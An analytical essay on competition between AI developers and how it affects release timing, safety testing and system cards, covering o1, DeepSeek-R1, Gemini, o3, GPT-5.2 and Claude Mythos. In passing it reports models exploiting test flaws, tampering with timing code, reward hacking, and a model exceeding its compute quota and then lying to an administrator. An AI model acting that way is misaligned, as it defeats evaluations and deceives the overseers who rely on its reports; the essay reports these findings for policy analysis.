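In one of the tests, a hacking exercise, o1-preview had to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. It unexpectedly found a fault in the test system, used it to start a modified copy of the program, and got the text without solving the puzzle. OpenAI considered this harmless and added safeguards to the test system.

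METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had already tested, but it couldn't confidently say how capable they might be. METR tested an earlier version of the December model than the one OpenAI released.

The US and British governments' AI safety institutes also tested o1 and gave OpenAI their first findings before the model's public release. In the American tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35 per cent for the best older model. In the British tests, o1 did worse than the best older model on the easier of the two difficulty levels reported in the summary, and no better on the harder one.

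US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had only a limited time to test o1 and said that more time would have allowed clearer conclusions. The version they tested did not have all the planned safeguards, which made its abilities easier to see, but it had trouble using software tools, so the results may understate what the public version could do.

| | o1-preview and o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before release | 0.9 points behind | 2.2 points ahead |
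| Gap after release | 6.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Catch-up time | 130 days | 98 days |
| Source of the lead | New method | New method |
| Testing time | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outside testing | METR | METR and two government institutes |
| System card | At launch | At launch |
| Access | Early version first | 12 weeks after o1-preview |

OpenAI released o1-preview 12 weeks before o1, which could reflect restraint with the stronger o1 or haste with the weaker preview. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons, comes with 'medium risk'* (2024) reports that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the company was being cautious. OpenAI's announcement instead said it was starting with an early version because o1 still needed work to be as easy to use as existing models. OpenAI already had a much stronger version of o1 in September, when it published that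 version's scores.

The comparison between o1-preview and GPT-4o counts against the closeness hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level before both releases, yet OpenAI published o1-preview's system card immediately and GPT-4o's after 87 days. o1-preview's greater danger may explain some of the difference. The Washington Post's report on GPT-4o's hurried tests also came out between the two releases, and OpenAI had promised to allow more time for testing in future.

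### What rivals could learn from o1

OpenAI shows users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the full chain of thought. The company said it wanted to monitor the chains for signs of manipulation, which works only if the model can write freely, and it didn't want users to see whatever the model wrote. It also cited competitive advantage. A rival with the full chains could have trained its own model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation.

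Rivals still learned that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning worked at a large scale, and that longer thinking brought further gains. OpenAI published several of o1-preview's full chains as examples, and in October three of its researchers discussed the approach in a public OpenAI talk. OpenAI didn't say how it calculated rewards or what problems it used. But a company that knows a method works can spend heavily on it with much less risk of wasting the money.

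DeepSeek put a preview of its first reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later, and Google released its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December. Ten weeks is very little time to copy a method from a blog post, but DeepSeek, at least, had a head start. Its researchers had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm they later used for R1 seven months before o1-preview, in February 2024.

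### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the model, read its full reasoning and study the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A later version of the paper added many of the settings, more detail about the data, and safety tests.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without giving it any examples of good reasoning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had learned only to continue text. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program checked them by comparing mathematical results with known answers or running code against tests. An answer received one reward if it was correct and another if it had the required format.

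The algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer *i*, and the standard deviation in the denominator measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and the format rewards are all equal. Each correct answer has an $A_i$ of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is wrong, its $A_i$ is about −3.9, while each correct answer has about +0.3. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward. Comparing answers within a group makes this second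 model unnecessary.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16 to 78 per cent during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although training rewarded only the final answer and the format. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to make a usable product.

| Model or stage | Training | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard (general requests) |
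|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1, stage 1 | Thousands of readable examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1, stage 3 | About 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, stage 4 | Reinforcement learning, also for helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8 | 92.3 |

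R1-Zero was already almost as good at mathematics as the final R1. The other training stages mostly made the model pleasant to use. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used reward models, which estimate how much people would like an answer, for only the final 400. It limited their use because with more training the model tended to find ways to raise its scores without giving better answers.

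The method takes little extra computation if a developer already has a good base model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total, against 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model released less than four weeks earlier. With roughly 6 per cent more computation, R1 scored 6.7 points higher on the ECI, equivalent to about five months of frontier progress.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works best where a program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check this way. They also report no huge improvement from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 in software engineering, where checking took too long for large-scale training.

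### The dispute over copying

In late January 2025, OpenAI told reporters it had evidence, which it didn't publish, that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using those outputs to build competing products. Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, also wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Both statements can be true, since a company can work out a method for itself and still train on a rival's outputs.

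Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that in the last phase of its training they didn't deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so DeepSeek's model may have learned from OpenAI's indirectly. They say the reasoning examples in R1's later training stages came from DeepSeek's own models.

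I think it's unlikely that R1 was mainly a copy of o1. Ordinary users of o1 couldn't see its full reasoning, and R1-Zero reached a high level by training on rewards computed by a program. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the model already sometimes produces. Guo and colleagues credit the worked mathematics and code in the base model's data for making this possible. If OpenAI's models wrote a substantial part of that material, they made DeepSeek's task easier. People outside the two companies don't know how much easier, or whether DeepSeek also collected outputs on purpose.

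R1 shows how well distillation works when the reasoning is visible. DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's outputs, and they reasoned much better than the originals. After R1's release in January 2025, developers could imitate a strong reasoning model without access to o1's hidden chains of thought.

### Three answers to how long it took to catch up

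Depending on what counts as catching up, rivals took between ten weeks and more than six months.

| What the rival achieved | First rival model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Using the same kind of method | DeepSeek's preview | 69 |
| Matching the September scores | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Taking the lead | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 194 |

Overtaking OpenAI took longest because OpenAI kept improving its models. R1 beat o1-preview and o1-mini, but OpenAI had already released o1, which scored 3.0 points higher than R1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 in February, well inside the margin of error, and Google passed o1 in March.

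In models of AI races, the first date may matter as much as the final one, because once rivals were using a similar method, OpenAI had reason to doubt that even its 8.4-point gap in December would last.

### OpenAI's response to R1

About a week after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an impressive model, particularly for its price. He promised much better models and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

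This is unusually direct evidence that a leading developer meant to hurry because of a rival. It fits the closeness hypothesis, since R1 had cut OpenAI's lead to 3.0 points. It also fits the prize hypothesis, because R1 was free to download and so threatened OpenAI's sales even though o1 was the stronger model.

There is less evidence that OpenAI acted on the promise. It released o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1, but it had already said in December that the model would come out around the end of January. It announced the stronger o3 on 20 December, a month before R1, and didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Altman didn't mention testing in his promise. A company can bring a release forward by cutting safety work, but it can also do so by moving staff from other projects or selling a finished model it was holding back.

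DeepSeek's own release was less cautious in one respect, because people who download R1 can run it without safety filters. In the longer version of DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and say that filters around the model make it safer. They also acknowledge that further training could weaken the built-in protections. The release fits the hypothesis that being behind raises risk, but DeepSeek had released its earlier models in the same way, so the size of the gap in January 2025 probably had little to do with the decision.

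## Two short Google leads in 2025 and OpenAI's replies

Google DeepMind took the top ECI score from OpenAI twice in 2025, and OpenAI took it back within about three weeks both times. Gemini 2.5 Pro led from 25 March until OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April. Gemini 3 Pro led from 18 November until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

The table compares each developer with its strongest rival just before and just after its own release, using Epoch AI's July 2026 scores.

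| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before release | About 6 points behind | 2.2 behind | 4.3 behind | 3.0 behind |
| Gap after release | 2.2 ahead | 2.2 ahead | 3.0 ahead | 1.3 ahead |
| Catch-up time | 22 days | 84 days | 23 days | 56 days |
| System card | 22 days later | At launch | At launch | At launch |

In each case the developer was behind when it released its model, so these releases mainly test whether being behind makes a developer less careful. The margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The range is 150.9 to 160.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 152.2 to 161.4 for GPT-5.2 Pro. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also tied on a coding index from Artificial Analysis.

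### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and pointed out that Google's announcement never mentioned safety. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics said Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international summit.

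Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 on 16 April, the day OpenAI released o3. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card's safety information "meager". Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that the card left out key safety results. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments.

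In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed the promise of a dangerous capabilities report from the card's introduction and written there that it might add new evaluations to the card itself.

The longer report appeared in late June, three months after the release. Google had tied its deadline to general availability, so calling the model a preview gave the company extra time even though the public was already using it.

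In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's reply that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Outsiders can't tell whether those checks were complete by March, in which case the missing model card suggests secrecy, or whether Google released the model before it knew the results.

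### Days to test o3

Five days before o3 came out, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers were worried about a rushed release without enough safeguards. According to a summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and groups assessing OpenAI's models had recently had just days to evaluate them, and that testing had become less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares this with six months for GPT-4 and says OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

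As with GPT-4o, this comparison is between all the safety work on one model and only the last tests of another. In o3's system card, OpenAI (2025) describes testing the model throughout training and then running a final set of automated tests on the versions it might launch. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December, 117 days before releasing it. It therefore had some form of the model throughout that time, but testers had little time with a nearly finished version.

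METR tested earlier versions of o3 for 15 days. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it did the work in "a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) fit METR's account. The longest continuous access any outside tester had to o3 before release was between two and three weeks. Testers had a higher request limit than ordinary customers, and OpenAI also provided versions without safety filters or without training to refuse.

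The security company Irregular, listed in the system card under its former name, Pattern Labs, called its own evaluation of o3 comprehensive. But OpenAI told the institute that testers need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, so there may be complaints that the public hasn't heard.

The outside tests found behaviour that a quick automated check could miss. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1 per cent of its attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, the model tampered with the program that measured the speed. METR counted successful cheating as failure, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen an implausibly good result. In a test by Apollo Research, a model was told not to change its computing quota but raised it from 100 credits to 500, then told an administrator that it had kept to the limit.

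Hurried testing is also more likely to underestimate a model's risk than to overestimate it, because more time to find better prompts and tools can reveal abilities that a first attempt missed. This matters most when a model is already close to a threshold. OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, but wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

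There is less evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro made OpenAI hurry. On 4 April, ten days after Google took the lead, Altman announced that o3 and o4-mini would come out in "a couple of weeks" and that OpenAI would delay GPT-5. But according to *OpenAI o3 Released* (Lam, 2025), OpenAI had originally planned to launch o3 in early 2025, so an April release wasn't ahead of schedule. Altman had also promised in January, after DeepSeek released R1, to bring some releases forward. If OpenAI was hurrying by April, it may have started before Google took the lead.

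### The code red

OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 Pro is easier to trace. On 1 December, 13 days after Google's release, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also notes that Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT threatened its search business.

In the memo, Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and put off work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told a conference that a big part of the aim was to improve the models faster in certain areas, Fortune (2025) reported. None of these accounts lists safety testing among the delayed work.

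*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* links the memo to falling ChatGPT traffic and fears of losing consumers to Google. This makes it hard to tell how much OpenAI was reacting to being behind and how much it was protecting a valuable market. It would have had reason to worry about losing users even if the two companies' models had been level.

The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date to 9 December under pressure from competitors. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes the report. OpenAI released the model on 11 December. If the report is right, OpenAI brought the release forward by at most 20 days.

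OpenAI's executives told reporters that GPT-5.2 should not be seen as a response to Gemini 3 and that the company had worked on it for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, as saying that the code red helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

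These accounts are mostly compatible, because a company can work on a model for months and still change the launch date at the end. They differ only on why the model came out that week.

The release dates don't show whether OpenAI brought a late GPT-5.2 Pro forward to keep to its usual pace or simply launched it on schedule. OpenAI's previous three record-setting models had stayed on top for 55, 58 and 61 days before its next one replaced them. GPT-5.2 Pro arrived 65 days after GPT-5 Pro, about when the next record was due.

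The Wall Street Journal reported that some OpenAI employees had asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2 and that executives had overruled them. Improving the model would not necessarily have meant making it safer. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a detailed review of the model, cautions that the objectors may have been a small minority and finds no sign of recklessness. GPT-5.2 came out 28 days after GPT-5.1, and the review's larger concern is that a company releasing a new model every month can hardly give each one enough safety attention.

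### GPT-5.2's known faults

OpenAI published GPT-5.2's system card on launch day, and the card includes several bad results. The model came in an Instant version, which answers quickly, and a Thinking version, which reasons before answering. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant: safe answers despite attempts to get round its rules | 97.6% | 87.8% |
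| Thinking: safe answers in hard conversations about mental health | 68.4% | 91.5% |
| Thinking: deceptive answers in real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Thinking: deceptive answers about a missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Thinking: deceptive answers in coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

OpenAI attributed part of the drop in the first row to grading errors. The rest appeared to be a real decline in how the Instant version handled some requests for help with illegal activity. OpenAI said it would investigate this decline for future updates. With more time, it could have done so before the launch.

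However, waiting would have kept people on GPT-5.1, which did much worse on mental health and deceived users more often. For everyday harms like these, a quick release can be safer if the new model is better than the current one. This argument doesn't apply to dangerous abilities that the older model lacks.

OpenAI also had fewer new decisions to make about GPT-5.2 than about a first model of its kind. It had treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, so it gave GPT-5.2 the same rating and safeguards. It judged that the model had no plausible chance of reaching "High" in hacking or in improving AI itself. Only one outside evaluation, on hacking, has its own heading in GPT-5.2's system card, whereas o3's card describes work by METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as well as access for two government institutes.

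Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety procedures. That can be true of a hurried release too, because the procedures may not allow enough time.

### What three weeks can change

OpenAI couldn't have trained o3 or GPT-5.2 from scratch in response to Google. It had announced o3 more than three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff is 31 August 2025, 79 days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI could have trained the model's reasoning or style after that date, but it had probably settled most of the model by then.

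Outsiders were also using GPT-5.2 before the code red. Matt Shumer, a user quoted in the review, had access from 25 November, a week after Gemini 3 Pro's release and six days before Altman's memo. OpenAI told reporters that business customers had tested the model for "several weeks", and Kahn also concludes from this that the model was complete before the memo.

A rival's release can therefore affect only when a nearly finished model comes out and how it is finished, though the finishing can still change the model a lot. Between previewing o3 in December and releasing it in April, OpenAI added the ability to use images, reduced the computing power available for each answer and trained the model further for chat and other products, according to ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle benchmark for AI. Safety tests on the December version couldn't fully show how safe the April one was.

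| Stage | Safety work at that stage | Can a rival's release shorten it within three weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | Removing harmful material from the data | No |
| Later training | Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only the last rounds |
| Tests on unfinished versions | Automated tests, early outside access | Barely, since most are over |
| Tests on the launch version | Final automated tests, attacks by people, outside testing | Yes |
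| Repairs | Fixing faults and testing again | Yes |
| Launch | System card, access limits, gradual rollout | Yes |

A shorter schedule is least likely to affect automated tests, because software can run many of them at once. It is more likely to affect work that depends on people. Outside testers need a nearly finished model and time to read what it did, and the developer then needs time to fix what they found. If OpenAI moved GPT-5.2's release earlier by the maximum of 20 days, that was longer than the 15 days METR spent on o3. Even two fewer weeks could have removed most of an evaluation that long, although the reports on GPT-5.2 don't mention OpenAI cancelling one.

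In the 2013 race model, each team chooses a single level of safety for the whole project. In these two episodes, OpenAI had made most of its safety choices before it saw what Google would release, so each Gemini release could affect only the last part of the work. That limits how much one surprise release can reduce safety. But a company that expects such surprises can plan short tests for every model from the start. Competition would then shorten its testing even if it never changed a release date in response to a rival.

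### Earlier documents at the same speed

Google published its model card sooner in the second episode. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Gemini 3 Pro's card to 18 November, the day of the launch, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's came 22 days after launch. OpenAI published its cards at launch in both April and December.

Google was several points behind before both releases and ahead after both, yet it published a card with only the second, so the gap between the companies doesn't explain the difference. The protests over Gemini 2.5 Pro are a more likely cause, and so are the legal deadlines that were pushing several companies to publish more about safety.

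OpenAI's two reply times, 22 and 23 days, may be similar by coincidence rather than because it reacts at a steady speed. A company that sets a new record every two months will, on average, do so about a month after a rival's release, even if it ignores rivals. Two replies of about three weeks are consistent with that, and also with a company that moves its launch dates by a week or two in response to rivals.

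Publishing a system card on launch day also doesn't show that testing took longer. OpenAI could write GPT-5.2's card quickly because the safeguards were largely the same as GPT-5's. The companies known to have had the model for several weeks, including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, were testing it for their own businesses. It is not known how long anyone spent checking the final version for dangerous abilities.

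## Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model held back from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it had no plans to make it generally available. OpenAI had the top public score on the ECI, and Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 2.4 points behind. Mythos probably put Anthropic ahead, but only selected organisations could use it.

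### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave 11 partners access to Mythos, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, a rival AI developer. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were to use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers had an equally capable one. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

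Anthropic was concerned that Mythos could both find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker might use, and write exploits, which are programs that use them. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that exploits were the greater worry because Mythos could combine several steps into a complete attack.

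Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to limit access, as the company stated in the system card released with the announcement. Anthropic also judged in the card that catastrophic risks remained low.

Anthropic opened the model to its own staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. It first spent 24 hours checking that an early version wouldn't damage its internal systems, a check it had never done before. Staff came to use the model heavily for coding and generating data, according to Anthropic's report on the model's risks. Keeping a model from the public doesn't reduce the risk that it might tamper with its developer's own systems.

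*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of breaking its policy on when to discuss a new model's risks. Anthropic says many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April.

### How far ahead Mythos was

Epoch AI's July 2026 table has no score for Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, a public model from the same family, was released by Anthropic in June and scored 161.0. If Mythos was about as capable, it led GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.1 points in April, which is equivalent to two and a half months of progress. This estimate is rough. It could be too high because Fable 5 is a later model, or too low because of Fable 5's refusals.

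METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's tasks were nearly saturated, so the estimate is a lower limit and doesn't show the size of the model's lead.

Anthropic used its own version of the ECI to compare Mythos with its earlier models and found that its progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the earlier period ends. It attributed the speedup to particular advances by its human researchers. By that account, Mythos had a lead based on new methods, but Anthropic shared the details only with outside reviewers, so the public can't check the claim.

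*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared Mythos with other companies' models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

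Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

### GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. A week later, AISI reported that the model had finished the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also did slightly better than Mythos on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

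In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos and raised GPT-5.5's result to 3 of 10. The second simulation in the table, Cooling Tower, is an attack on an industrial control system.

| Test | Mythos, early version | Mythos, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks | 68.6% | Not reported | 71.4% |
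| 32-step network attack | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Never finished | 3 of 10 | Never finished |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that many early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners. GPT-5.5 matched the weaker version within 16 days, but not the partners' version.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well. If the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the 32-step attack, a gap of 6 to 3 or larger would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

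Epoch AI's combined hacking index is better evidence. It covers about 15 benchmarks, most of which test writing exploits. Epoch AI found that the partners' version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Allowing for the 16 days between them, Mythos led GPT-5.5 by about four months. The uncertainty ranges overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5, but the best estimate of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is below Anthropic's minimum of six months.

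Mythos's lead in finding vulnerabilities is less certain. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic's free credits also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

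Sixteen days is too short to build a model in response, so OpenAI and Anthropic had reached similar abilities separately. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that models increasingly gain hacking skill as a by-product of getting better at programming and working independently. If so, a developer can lose its lead in a dangerous skill to a rival that wasn't trying to catch up in it.

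### OpenAI's criticism and its own restrictions

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" that would keep AI in the hands of fewer people. Ten days after that remark, OpenAI was offering a special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to selected security experts. Jordamøn (2026) concludes in *The AI Landscape* that OpenAI had adopted the approach it criticized.

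That is only partly right, because the companies restricted different things. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards against hacking and kept the less restricted version for vetted defenders. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public altogether, even from people who wanted it for ordinary programming or research. Altman could, without contradicting himself, object to withholding a whole model while limiting the most dangerous uses of OpenAI's own.

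### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models as capable as Mythos widely once it had better safeguards. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model. For public models, it intended to use classifiers, which are smaller programs that check for dangerous requests and answers.

| Type of request | Example | Plan for public models |
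|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing a computer worm | Block |
| Risky, with some legitimate uses | Writing an exploit | Block in many or most cases |
| Usually legitimate | Finding vulnerabilities | No general block announced |

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that route risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners got the less restricted Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks.

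Within days, the US Commerce Department issued its order suspending Fable 5, but by September Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.1. In October the company expanded its programme for security professionals into three levels of access, which replaced the arrangements under Project Glasswing.

Mythos Preview's record uses the same measures as the other releases:

| | Claude Mythos Preview |
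|---|---|
| Gap before release | 2.4 points behind, counting public models |
| Gap after release | No public ECI score; perhaps 3 points ahead |
| Catch-up time | 16 days for an early version on AISI's tests; longer for the partners' version |
| Source of the lead | New method, by Anthropic's account |
| Testing time | Six weeks of internal use before the announcement; total unknown |
| Outside testing | METR, Epoch AI and government organisations, among others |
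| System card | With the announcement |
| Access | About 50 organisations |

### Caution, or other reasons to hold back

Anthropic held its best model back from public sale for nine weeks, though no rule required it to. It also expected a long lead, so it had reason to think the delay would do it little harm. This fits the hypothesis that close races make releases less careful.

GPT-5.5 showed that Anthropic's lead was much shorter than expected, yet the company waited another 47 days before releasing Fable 5. This delay fits less well with the idea that close rivals make developers hurry. But Anthropic may have had little choice. Its safeguards may not have been ready, and Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged the company not to widen access.

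The danger itself is a simpler explanation. A company that believes its model could help criminals break into most of the world's software has reason to restrict it, whatever its lead. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted this argument on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's restrictions also support this explanation, because OpenAI had the best public model and Anthropic didn't, yet both limited access to hacking abilities within a month of each other.

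Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone. After the free credits, it charged partners $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Prices four to five times as high suggest that Mythos is expensive to run, but prices also depend on what customers will pay, and Anthropic didn't mention a shortage.

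Anthropic also had benefits that offset some of the sales it gave up by restricting the model. The announcement drew wide publicity and introduced Mythos to some of the world's largest software buyers. Limited access made it harder for most rivals to train on the model's answers. Anthropic's staff could still use Mythos, and in a company survey they estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company thought this less than doubled the overall pace of its research, but even a smaller gain would help it build its next model.

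Anthropic probably limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because of the danger it posed, and the expected lead made it easier to act on that danger. Publicity and computing costs could explain limited access to almost any new model, but they don't explain why Anthropic chose partners that maintain critical software, or why Fable 5 came with safeguards against hacking.

### When a head start helps defenders

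*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models what happens if a developer gives a new model to defenders before attackers can use it. The defender has to find a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the same flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each side tries one step a week, and better AI raises the chance that the step succeeds.

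Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate those chances. By their estimates, either side has a 31 per cent chance of finding a flaw in a given week with Mythos, so finding it takes 3.2 weeks on average (1/0.31). With Claude Opus 4.6, the chance is 22 per cent and the average is 4.5 weeks.

The table adds up the steps for a single flaw, using the paper's estimates. Defenders have Mythos from the start in every row but the last, and attackers use Opus 4.6 until they get a model as strong as Mythos. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that attackers can't work backwards from a patch.

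| When attackers get a model as strong as Mythos | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| 2 weeks later | 10.2 weeks | 7.7 weeks |
| 6 weeks later | 10.2 weeks | 9.0 weeks |
| 12 weeks later | 10.2 weeks | 10.4 weeks |
| Never | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Neither side gets one | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos together, the attacker's advantage grows from 1.5 to 3.1 weeks. Both get faster, but the attacker gains more because Mythos improved most at writing exploits. The defender benefits from having better AI than the attacker, and how capable the AI is when both sides have the same model matters much less. In the full model, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's losses.

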